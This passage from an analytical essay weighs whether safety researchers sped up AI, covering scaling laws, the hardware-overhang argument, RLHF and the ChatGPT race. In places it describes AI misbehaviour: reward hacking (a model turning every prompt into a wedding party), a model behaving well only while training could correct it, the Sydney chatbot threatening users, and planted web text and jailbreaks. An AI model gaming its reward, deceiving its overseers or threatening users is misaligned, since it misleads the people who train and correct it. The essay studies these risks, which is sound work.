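Paul Christiano's role is disputed. Sebastian Mallaby names him, along with Amodei and Irving, as a supporter of the rapid scaling that in Mallaby's view set off the race between labs. Mallaby is referring to GPT-2, and Christiano has told Ngo that he did not support scaling it up. Ngo's understanding is that Christiano opposed the strategy inside OpenAI and Irving supported it. If so, Christiano should not be held responsible for the arguments in its favour. But he stayed until the start of 2021 and helped make the resulting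 models more useful by training them with human feedback. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he guesses that his work on feedback and early language models put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, though not among the top ten, and that it brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The same method would presumably give a much larger figure for Amodei.

### The scaling laws paper

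In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, turned the belief in scale into equations. They trained many language models of different sizes, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters, and measured how well each predicted text it had not seen. When a model has enough data and trains for long enough, its error follows a simple rule:

L(*N*) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076

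Here *N* is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary. *L* is the loss, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Each doubling of *N* multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, which is a reduction of about 5%.

For a model the size of GPT-2, the formula gives a loss of about 2.30, which means that the model typically gives the right continuation a probability of 10%. For one the size of GPT-3 it gives 1.60, or a probability of 20%. (This is only an illustration, because OpenAI trained the two models on different text and GPT-3 was far larger than anything in the study.)

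A hundredfold increase in size is a lot for a gain from 10% to 20%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these scaling laws describe diminishing returns. The returns to computing power are even worse. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.05, so halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much computing power.

The paper mattered because the improvement was predictable. A lab could train a few small models, draw a line through the results and estimate how well a much larger one would predict text before paying to train it. Kaplan and colleagues did not see the trend weaken at the top of their range, though they noted that it must flatten eventually. Anyone asking for tens of millions of dollars to train one model now had a graph to show. Investors could not use the graph to predict which abilities the model would gain, because it showed only the average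 prediction error over all kinds of text.

Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research, and Amodei provided guidance throughout. Ngo credits the paper with doing a lot to alert academic researchers to the possibility of AGI. He also held its publication against Amodei, but withdrew the claim after learning that OpenAI had kept the paper back for about six months. Ngo had no inside information, and had inferred Amodei's attitude from the fact that Amodei led the team. He still finds it odd that a paper could be published against its team leader's wishes, and suspects that the commenter's source for Amodei's opposition was too kind to Amodei.

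The evidence for the delay is strong enough to refute Ngo's original claim, but the delay probably made little difference to the race. Another group had already found a similar law for an older type of neural network, so someone else would probably have discovered this one. Later in 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, and every rival could see that the predicted gains were real. Anyone who objected to publishing the graph had more reason to object to publishing the model.

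### Irving takes the idea to DeepMind

DeepMind's leaders expected AGI to come from agents that learn by acting in simulated worlds. Legg had started a secretive team that trained AIs to control characters in them. For a while the team was building a world called Gaia, where agents were supposed to become intelligent by hunting and eating each other, as animals had during evolution. Ngo doesn't think anything came of it. Demis Hassabis doubted that a system could learn much from language alone, because he thought words have no "grounding" without experience of the world.

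Irving joined OpenAI in 2017, already hoping to work on *debate*, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge who is right. When he moved to DeepMind two years later, he told colleagues that Hassabis was exaggerating the problem. He argued that people's writing contains what they have learned from their experience of the world. Mallaby, whom Ngo quotes at length, adds that Irving knew OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. Although he couldn't say so openly, he could tell DeepMind to hurry.

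In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports that Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, beat earlier language models on about 81% of the tasks with comparable results. Scale helped most in areas such as reading comprehension and fact-checking, and less in logic and mathematics. Irving is listed last among the paper's many authors, and one section discusses how language models might speed up research into safer AI.

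According to the paper's history of the field, the largest models of this type before GPT-3 included one with 8.3 billion parameters and another with 11 billion, so other companies were already scaling. GPT-3 took about ten times as much computing as any earlier model. If the cost of computing halves every two years, a lab with a tenth of OpenAI's budget would have needed 6.6 years to afford the same model, or 3.3 years if the cost halves every year. Both figures are probably too high because other labs' budgets were growing too. But it seems plausible that a model of that size would have come a year or two later without OpenAI, and Amodei deserves a good part of the credit or blame for that.

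Irving probably changed DeepMind much more than he changed the size of the world's largest model. By the time Rae and colleagues published the Gopher paper, one rival had released a model with 178 billion parameters and others had announced one with 530 billion. Still, he was a safety researcher who brought news of a race from another lab to DeepMind, which then joined it.

Irving later left for the UK government's AI Security Institute. He wrote that safety work inside labs both improves safety and speeds up AI. He also wrote that the arguments for it were often correct, but that he found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

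### Whether safety research needed stronger models

The earliest language models were too weak for the research these people wanted to do. In 2017 Radford helped Christiano try human feedback on a language model built from an older kind of network, but the results weren't promising enough to pursue. Amodei told Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model that could have "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Irving remembers struggling to get models to follow instructions until his team decided, "OK, let's just make the language models stronger."

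Christiano also has a more general reason for wanting strong models. He expects the great majority of useful safety work to come when researchers have systems close to being dangerous, because they can then study realistic failures. He has in mind, for example, a model that behaves well in training only because it has learned that misbehaving there will get it corrected, which researchers could not have studied in a program that could barely write sentences.

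It is less clear how strong the model had to be. In 2019, alongside its work on GPT-2, OpenAI used human feedback to train models to summarise articles, so some of the research Amodei wanted was possible before GPT-3. A researcher who can name an experiment that fails on today's model and explain why a larger one would help has a decent case for building the larger one. Christiano's failed prototype meets that standard. It is harder to see which experiment required a model a hundred times the size of GPT-2, or why the safety team had to be the first to train it.

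Being first is an advantage if the lab can study a model privately before anyone copies it. Hao reports that Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale as fast as possible but not to release the result immediately. OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, so any period of private study was short.

Training a model early doesn't necessarily give researchers longer to prepare, even if the model is kept secret. Suppose dangerous AI will arrive five years after a model like GPT-3. If OpenAI trains the model two years early and dangerous AI still arrives on its original date, safety researchers have seven years to learn from the model. But if dangerous AI also arrives two years early, they still have only five years with the model, and they lose two years they could have spent on other work. The argument for building stronger models therefore only works if progress slows down afterwards,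 and the overhang argument is meant to explain why it would.

### Whether language models were the safer path

Ngo recalls various people at DeepMind arguing that language models were a safer way to reach AGI than reinforcement learning, the company's usual approach. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries things and repeats whatever earns a higher score. Such an agent may learn to pursue the score in ways its designers never wanted, and its reasoning can be impossible to read. A language model starts from human writing and produces words that people can inspect. Sam Marks told Ngo that he thinks the choice of language models is a big reason today's AIs are relatively well behaved, which is some evidence that the argument was sound.

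Ngo doubts that the people who made this argument were sincere. If reinforcement learning frightened them, he says, they should have been very reluctant to apply it to language models, yet alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all did so. This is a fair point about how work on language models came to include reinforcement learning, but it is weaker evidence about motives. Someone can think that training an agent from scratch in a game is dangerous and that adjusting a model already trained on human text is much less so. They could be wrong about that and still be sincere.

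His more serious objection is that language turned out to be a crucial bottleneck for AI in general, so removing it sped up everything. Calling language models safer than game-trained agents ignores how long each would take to reach AGI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that language models lead to AGI in 2035 with a 10% chance of catastrophe, and game-trained agents lead to it in 2050 with a 20% chance if nobody learns anything more about safety in the meantime. Language models are the better choice only if 15 extra years of research and politics would fail to halve the risk from the agents. Since Gaia seems to have gone nowhere, the alternative may have been more slow than dangerous.

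Scale also had mixed effects on behaviour. Rae and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to give toxic responses to toxic prompts, which meant they needed more supervision. Larger models were also better at recognising toxic text, so they could do more of the supervising.

This argument seems better supported than the claim that safety research needed GPT-3, at least for DeepMind, where Irving persuaded people to switch approaches. It is less convincing as a defence of OpenAI's hurry, since a lab can choose language models without scaling them as fast as possible.

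### What the overhang argument claims

The fear that a stock of spare chips could let AI leap ahead goes back at least to a 2008 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson. Christiano has written that in OpenAI's early days, people there often gave this fear as a reason not to want slower progress.

A commenter on *What just happened?* explained the argument as saying that speeding up AI now makes progress slower *at a given level of capability* than it would otherwise have been at that level. AI reaches that level earlier, when there is less hardware and less unspent money available to push past it quickly. The argument does not claim that speeding up AI now delays AGI. People who use it accept the earlier date because they want as many months as possible with AI that is nearly dangerous, when they expect both alignment research and politics to be much easier.

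Christiano applies the same reasoning to money. He would much rather the first AI to transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a company already spending $10 billion will find it hard to spend ten times more the following year.

A toy example with invented numbers shows what has to be true for this to work. Each level of AI is a doubling of the computing power that goes into the largest model, and 2020 is level 0. Cheaper chips add one level a year. Once labs start racing, higher spending adds two more levels a year, until they have raised their budgets about a thousandfold (ten levels) and can afford no more. AI is nearly dangerous from level 15 and can take over at level 18.

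If the race starts in 2020, AI climbs three levels a year and reaches level 15 in 2025, when the money runs out. The last three levels then take three years. If the race starts in 2025, AI is only at level 5 that year, but it climbs three levels a year through the nearly dangerous range.

| | Reaches level 15 | Reaches level 18 | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race starts in 2020, spending hits its limit | Start of 2025 | Start of 2028 | 3 years |
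| Race starts in 2025 | Spring 2028 | Spring 2029 | 1 year |
| Race starts in 2020, spending keeps rising | Start of 2025 | Start of 2026 | 1 year |

In the first row, racing early gives people two more years with nearly dangerous AI but takes away three years and four months before that. This is a good trade if a year with nearly dangerous AI is worth more than about one and two-thirds of the earlier years. Christiano would surely say it is. He thinks bringing a ChatGPT-like awakening forward by a week did no major harm, partly because people were doing so little work each week in 2018 to reduce the risk.

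The last row has the same early start but no limit on spending. People get one year with nearly dangerous AI, the same as if the race had started late, but that year comes more than three years sooner, so racing early has gained them nothing.

### Objections to it

Ngo's first objection is that early work lets people do more later, so in the most obvious model, starting sooner means getting further. The commenter replied that this concerns what people can do on a given date. They may well be further ahead in 2027 and still progress more slowly at level 15 than they otherwise would have. That is a good answer as long as the supply of hardware grows independently of what AI can do.

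However, impressive models also speed up the growth of the hardware supply, because they attract money that buys chips and the factories to make them. According to figures Ngo cites, AI investment accounted for 39% of real economic growth in the United States in the first nine months of 2025, and five technology companies now spend more on capital projects than the whole world invests in producing oil and natural gas. Even the commenter who defended the overhang argument most carefully accepted that impressive demonstrations could undermine it. Another commenter replied that chip factories are already working at capacity, so more money can't produce much more hardware soon. But factories take only a few years to build, and some of the money is going into removing such bottlenecks.

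Sam Altman's plans for new chip factories contradicted what he had told both Ngo and the public. *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety* quotes a February 2023 post in which he made the same overhang argument.

Defenders of early scaling can still argue that a boom would have come whenever the race began. One commenter on Ngo's post thinks that hardware production would have risen even more steeply if the race had started later, and that in the meantime only MIRI and a few friends would have been thinking about alignment. In the toy example, a late race that climbed six levels a year would leave only six months in the nearly dangerous range. This is the best defence of early scaling, but it works only if a late boom would have been much faster than the present one, which is already very fast. Another commenter, who used to find the overhang argument extremely convincing, now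 thinks recent events count against it. This commenter doubts that cheaper chips would have made things move all that much faster if the enthusiasm for language models had come four years later.

The remaining objection is that AI may soon improve itself through better software, without more chips. Ngo doesn't expect this, but notes that many people in AI safety, including Christiano, take it seriously. If it happens, using up the spare hardware early won't have prevented a sudden jump, and everyone who sped AI up for that reason will only have brought the jump closer.

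The reply is that software research needs computers too. An AI looking for better training methods has to run experiments, and with less hardware it will run fewer. If the pace of research is proportional to computing power, a jump that takes a year on one stock of chips takes six months on twice as many. So having less hardware would still slow the jump. But six months is a modest gain compared with several years of lost preparation. Someone else in the thread added that AI now looks most likely to start improving itself just when hardware investment is growing fastest, which would make the attempt to use up the overhang about as badly timed as possible.

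### Whether earlier AI is more dangerous

All of this assumes that a year of preparation is worth something. On the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* calls the overhang argument "pretty bad" and says racing would be suicidal because people are too far from knowing how to align AI. If the problem needs decades of work, every year before the last stage counts, and it hardly matters whether that stage lasts one year or three. But Christiano thinks most of the work requires experiments on nearly dangerous systems, in which case the last stage matters much more than the years before it.

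Neither side can show that it is right until someone has solved the problem, but we can judge the decision to scale without settling their disagreement. Advancing AI is harmful on Yudkowsky's view, and on Christiano's it is harmful unless it also slows the last stage. Since the early start, spending and ability have both grown rapidly, with little sign so far of the slower progress that was supposed to make up for it. Scaling as fast as OpenAI did in 2019 and 2020 therefore more likely than not increased the risk. This conclusion is tentative, because the dangerous stage may not have begun and spending could still reach a limit before it does.

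The size of the harm is also uncertain. It depends mainly on how long GPT-3 would otherwise have taken and how much of the later investment it caused. Hao reports that after GPT-3, Google's leaders rejected a proposal to pool the company's computing power for one giant model, and changed their minds only after ChatGPT. If even GPT-3 was not enough to persuade them, scaling by itself did less to start the commercial race than its critics suggest.

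### What would settle it

If the overhang argument is right, growth in the computing power used to train the largest models should slow sharply as companies run out of money and chips, while people can still control the AI they have. If that growth continues until AI does most of the research itself, scaling early will have added no time at the stage when it was supposed to. Annual figures for the largest training runs and for chip production would show which is happening.

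Researchers could run an experiment to test the claim that safety work needed stronger models. They could take the alignment results obtained with GPT-3 and try to reproduce them on models with 1.5 billion and 11 billion parameters, using only methods known in 2020. If most of the results appear in the smaller models, GPT-3 was not necessary for them. If they appear only in GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Amodei was right that the research needed a model that large, though not necessarily about who should have built it.

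Evidence of the motives would have to come from documents. Around 2018 Amodei wrote a long defence of scaling, known as the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, which he has never released. It would be useful to know whether he discussed safety in it or explained how OpenAI would use the time it gained. Any written objections from Christiano would be just as useful, since they would show what a safety researcher inside the company could foresee before GPT-2 existed.

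## Did research on human feedback set off the commercial race?

In Hao's account, Google's leaders agreed to pool the company's computing power only because of ChatGPT. ChatGPT ran on a later model from the GPT-3 family, and OpenAI's most obvious addition was RLHF, which Paul Christiano and other alignment researchers had been developing since 2017. If RLHF is what made a chatbot popular enough to frighten Google, safety research did a lot to start the commercial race, but the researchers bear much less responsibility if people would have reacted in much the same way to a chatbot trained without it.

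### How RLHF works

A language model trained only to predict internet text will continue whatever text it receives, which is often not what the user wants. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which wrote the story.

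OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers. They first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This step is called *supervised fine-tuning*. Much of the argument about ChatGPT is over how far a lab could have got with this step alone.

The labelers then compared answers. A model wrote between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a labeler ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. From these pairs the researchers trained a second network, the *reward model*, to give every answer a score *r* that predicts which answer people will prefer. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a prediction:

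P(A preferred to B) = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that the labeler prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Only the gap matters, much as in chess ratings, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the labeler's choice. This quantity is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B, so surprising choices change the scores more.

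In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. But the reward model only approximates human judgement, and if the language model is trained too hard to raise its score, it will learn to give useless answers that score well. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* repeats a story of Christiano's about an OpenAI model that was rewarded for positive sentiment and ended up turning every prompt into a description of a wedding party.

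OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for straying from the supervised model:

training reward = *r*(answer) − β × ln(*p*_new / *p*_old)

Here *p*_new is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, *p*_old is the probability that the supervised model gave to it, and β sets how heavily the model is penalized for departing from the supervised model. Suppose β is 0.2 and an answer that scores 2 has become 100 times as likely as it was under the supervised model. Since ln(100) is about 4.6, the penalty is 0.92, which reduces the score to 1.08. An answer that scores 1.5 and is no more likely than before has no penalty, so it now ranks higher.

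### Why alignment researchers wanted it

People can often recognise behaviour that they can't demonstrate or define. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles eggs. Nobody knows how to write a scoring rule for that, and a robot could satisfy a simple rule without doing what its owner wants. Amodei, a co-author, described the same problem that year when he explained to Wiblin why AI might be dangerous.

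In the longer term, the researchers also wanted to supervise AI whose work is too difficult for people to judge. By about 2018 there were three related proposals for doing this. One was Irving's debate. In Christiano's *iterated amplification*, a person answers a hard question with help from several copies of an AI, and the next AI learns from the result. In Jan Leike's *recursive reward modelling*, AI assistants help people evaluate the work of a more capable AI. All three involve training a model on human judgements that are slow and expensive to collect.

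Christiano writes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought even the simple version of RLHF was impractical, so they had no interest in the harder problems that would follow. He expected the simple version to fail eventually, because people can't reliably evaluate the consequences of complicated actions, and an AI might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to correct. He built RLHF partly to get other researchers working on those failures.

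Ngo doubts that the engineering had much to do with the theory. He points out in *What just happened?* that Christiano's case for the safety of iterated amplification relied heavily on imitating people, but that the papers on language models added reinforcement learning because it performed better. He sees little in them that a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done differently. He knows of two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and says neither got very far. So the first step was useful to everyone, but the later steps that only safety researchers wanted mostly didn't follow. This doesn't make Christiano's reasons insincere, but it leaves him less benefit to weigh against any harm.

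### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

In the 2017 experiments, contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, usually within five seconds. An agent learned to control simulated robots or play Atari games from these choices, without seeing the real score. Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons for each robot task. Most tasks needed between 15 minutes and five hours of a person's time, and people judged less than 1% of what the agents did. New tricks such as a backflip needed about an hour. Christiano had considered using a program to imitate the human judge, but Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that real people would make a more compelling demonstration.

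Irving's team at OpenAI applied the method to language models. By 2019 it had results on summaries and writing style, which Ziegler and colleagues published. Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind. A second paper on summaries followed in 2020, and by then Christiano thought the method was ready for products. Ryan Lowe led the work of putting it into a product. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and Leike, who had moved from DeepMind, took over the alignment team.

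The product was InstructGPT. Its training used about 13,000 prompts for the supervised step, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning for the largest version took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a thousand trillion calculations a second.) In 85% of comparisons, labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the information supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

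In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for developers who paid to use its models. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as the first use of its alignment research in a product. It also explains that RLHF mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but users struggled to bring out. This makes the work difficult to classify, because a customer who couldn't get a usable summary out of GPT-3 had gained a new capability even if the model already had it.

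Ouyang and colleagues wrote that, for their customers' tasks, spending more money on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. This finding was useful to anyone who wanted to sell access to a language model. Ouyang and colleagues thought it was also good for safety, because companies are more likely to adopt alignment methods that don't make their products worse.

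### WebGPT, ChatGPT and the rival chatbots

John Schulman had been at OpenAI since it started. He developed the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT and co-wrote Amodei's 2016 paper on AI safety. By 2021 he was working on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. He presented WebGPT partly as an alignment project that would make models more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined him.

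A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT kept the question-and-answer format and training from human feedback but left out the browsing, which was unreliable. Ngo understands that it also used much of WebGPT's code, along with techniques from InstructGPT.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, DeepMind and Anthropic already had similar chatbots, and alignment researchers had helped to build all three. Irving co-wrote DeepMind's September paper on Sparrow, which the company had trained with human feedback to follow a list of rules and to support factual claims with evidence from a web search. Anthropic had also trained an assistant with human feedback but had held it back from release.

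The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch. UBS analysts could not recall a consumer internet application that had grown faster. About 13 million people a day visited ChatGPT that month, more than twice as many as in December. In January Microsoft also announced a further investment in OpenAI, which press reports put at $10 billion. In early February Google announced a chatbot called Bard, and a day later Microsoft presented one for its search engine, Bing.

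### Which model did the small one beat?

Christiano published his defence of RLHF on 25 January 2023. He argued that RLHF had so far had little effect on companies' profits, and that training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. In the comments, he added that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had used only supervised training on good dialogues.

Ngo's main evidence against this is OpenAI's statement, in its announcement of InstructGPT, that labelers preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Ngo adds in brackets that the larger model had gone through supervised fine-tuning, citing the paper's first chart. If he were right, reinforcement learning would have been worth more than a hundredfold increase in size, even compared with a model that had already learned from good examples.

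He is wrong about this. The larger model in that comparison was plain GPT-3, without any training on the labelers' examples or rankings. The mistake is easy to make because the chart uses the supervised 175-billion-parameter model as its baseline, showing how often labelers preferred each model to that one. But Ouyang and colleagues state in both the abstract and the chart's caption that the small model beat "the 175B GPT-3". The result shows what the whole procedure added, but not how much of that came from reinforcement learning, so it doesn't refute Christiano.

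Ngo would have had a stronger case with another comparison from the same paper, in which labelers preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model 73.4% of the time when both had 175 billion parameters. That corresponds to a gap of one point in the Bradley–Terry formula, as in the example above. This is a clear improvement, and Christiano is generous to say the supervised model did "nearly as well". But labelers still preferred the supervised model's answer in more than a quarter of cases, and a product somewhat worse than ChatGPT can still cause a sensation.

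Ngo also reports an objection from Beth Barnes, the founder of the evaluation group METR, that InstructGPT's advantage probably reflects overfitting, since OpenAI trained it to please the labelers. Labelers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, which partly answers her objection. But both groups came from the same staffing companies, so the result is weaker evidence about what the public would like.

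### Would supervised training have been enough?

Oliver Habryka told Christiano that he was "very confused" by the claim that RLHF had mattered little, since he saw it as almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano disagreed, saying that the underlying model had improved a good deal since GPT-3, that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk to ordinary users and made it easy to try, and that most people had not noticed how good language models had already become.

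Two models that OpenAI offered to developers provide close to a natural experiment on the effect of RLHF. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised learning on the answers that human reviewers had rated highest, and text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that text-davinci-003 was a real but modest improvement. Another person in the discussion had been unimpressed by the earlier model's conversation and found ChatGPT much better on the day it launched. Neither observation isolates the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may also have changed the training data.

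"Supervised training" is also an unclear alternative, because OpenAI had trained the earlier model on answers that people had picked as the best, which is itself a way of learning from human feedback. If nobody had studied the subject, OpenAI might have built neither model. Christiano's claim is more plausible if it means that OpenAI could have skipped the reinforcement learning than if it means that OpenAI could have skipped the whole line of research.

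A few weeks later Habryka found what he took to be better evidence. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. The pseudonymous writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained it on chat transcripts without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that a chatbot made that way was not commercially viable. Ngo also cites Sydney, and states as fact that Microsoft did not use RLHF. I would be more careful, because that was a guess, and the chatbot could also read web pages, so hostile users could plant text for it to find.

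Sydney does suggest a benefit that the labelers' ratings would miss, since those ratings measure how good an answer is on ordinary requests. A large company also needs to know what its chatbot will do when thousands of people try to make it misbehave, and two models that differ only modestly on ordinary requests could differ much more under that pressure. Habryka had argued from the start that keeping a chatbot from saying controversial things would be much harder with supervised training alone.

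OpenAI could probably have attracted attention in 2022 with a chatbot trained only by supervised learning. That chatbot would have been a worse product and a riskier one for a company to release under its name, so RLHF seems to have contributed to the race. But "set off" is too strong, because the decision to give the public a free chatbot probably mattered at least as much, and OpenAI didn't make that decision for the sake of alignment research.

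### Who else would have done it?

Christiano is sure that somebody would have developed RLHF eventually, and the history supports him. Other researchers had been training agents from human ratings and rankings since at least 2011, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as two earlier papers. Their contribution was to make it work with modern neural networks on much harder tasks.

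"Later" could still have meant much later. Habryka noted that OpenAI took a long time to get from GPT-3 to ChatGPT (he said a year and a half, but it was almost two and a half years) and that no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system in the meantime, except Anthropic, which had many of the same people. He overlooked DeepMind's Sparrow, but Irving had worked on human feedback at OpenAI before bringing that interest to DeepMind, so Sparrow is weak evidence that unconnected researchers were about to do the same.

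Christiano named Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, as the person most likely to have done the RLHF work in his place. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, and Christiano thought he would obviously have done this or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman was partly motivated by safety, and might not have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to commercial use. Christiano doubted this because Schulman wanted to make useful things, though nobody in the exchange asked Schulman.

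The problem of joint counterfactuals applies here too, because a shared decision to wait might have delayed the method by a year or more. We can't say precisely how long, since a commercial lab with a good language model and unhappy customers would have had a strong reason to look for a fix.

Another commenter told Christiano that if others would have done the work anyway, its effect must have been neutral. He replied that doing things sooner and differently matters, and that this is the main kind of effect anyone has in science. He is right, but doing things sooner and differently can cause harm as well as good. He also argued that withholding RLHF would have created an overhang, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then reacted more abruptly. Like the other versions of the overhang argument, this one is weakened by the fact that investment has shown little sign of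 slowing since ChatGPT.

In the exchange, Christiano himself gave what he called the most compelling argument against the value of his work. He had expected methods such as debate to start giving interesting results with fairly small language models, but he underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100. Most of the research that RLHF was supposed to make possible didn't work well even on GPT-3. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on problems that small models were good enough for.

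### The $10 billion estimate

In his first reply to Christiano, Habryka estimated that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He meant the total effect of setting Google and Microsoft against each other and raising OpenAI's valuation, not the sum that Microsoft was reported to be investing. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, and later attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF.

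Christiano first called Habryka's figure of $10 billion totally unreasonable, but the two were using different totals for AI investment. Habryka put worldwide investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including large companies' internal spending, so $10 billion was an increase of only 2 to 5%. Christiano was probably happy to agree with that. A third person thought Habryka's total was far too high, and guessed that the major companies could usefully spend about $50 billion between them that year. In that case $10 billion would have been a 20% increase, so either ChatGPT had a very large effect or the $10 billion figure was also too high.

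They still disagreed about how much the money sped up AI. Christiano thought that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka thought the extra money was three to five times as effective as average AI spending at bringing AGI closer, because more of it went to labs that were trying to build AGI. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race much more than that.

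Both ranges are for ChatGPT as a whole. If RLHF deserves half the credit, Habryka's range comes to four to eight weeks. If it deserves a tenth, which is my guess at a figure Christiano might accept, Christiano's range comes to one to three days. Both would shrink further if another lab would soon have done the same thing. These are guesses that two people made in a comment thread within months of the event, and the enormous growth in AI spending since then makes the low end harder to believe. Neither range covers Habryka's other worry, that two huge companies with less interest in safety had joined the race and would make AI harder to regulate.

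### Does "alignment" measure anything besides capability?

More broadly, Ngo complains that the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested a similar claim. They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then combined each model's scores into one capability score, using the weighted sum along which the models differed most (the first principal component). It accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models.

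They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, reversing the safety scores where necessary so that higher meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, zero means there is no consistent relation, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to be less safe on that test.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
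|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation, as graded by another model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other chatbots | 62.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
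| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge that could help make a biological weapon | −87.5% |

The results for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena matter most here because both measure what RLHF trains models to produce, which is answers that people prefer. By comparison, the ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that a lab could improve its "alignment" scores just by training a larger model, and then advertise the result as progress on safety.

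This is good evidence against using such scores as proof of safety, but weaker evidence that RLHF is capabilities research under another name. The correlations compare different models, while RLHF changes a single model, and its effect can differ greatly from the pattern across models. In the InstructGPT research, people preferred a small model with RLHF to one without it that was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI also found that RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on several standard language tests. Mixing some of the original training text back in reduced the losses, but InstructGPT still did worse than GPT-3 on a few of the tests, including translation. QuALITY scores are also not a fair measure of scalable oversight. Researchers use the QuALITY questions in experiments where a person supervises an AI, and a model's own score on them is little evidence of whether the supervision works.

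Two studies from 2026 extend the work to AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models. In one benchmark, models had to judge whether records of an agent's behaviour were unsafe. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on safe and unsafe records) correlated at 0.71 with scores on a test of general knowledge, but their accuracy on the safe records alone correlated at only 0.16. The correlation for safe records had been 0.85 after the first nine models. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) reports that, across eight phone-using agents, general capability correlated at 0.91 with one safety score but only 0.24 with another.

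Neither study exactly repeats the original, but both support its central point that the answer depends on the benchmark. One of the correlations Wang and colleagues found almost vanished when they added more models. Their sample was not much smaller than the 26 chat models in the original, which is a reason for caution about all these figures.

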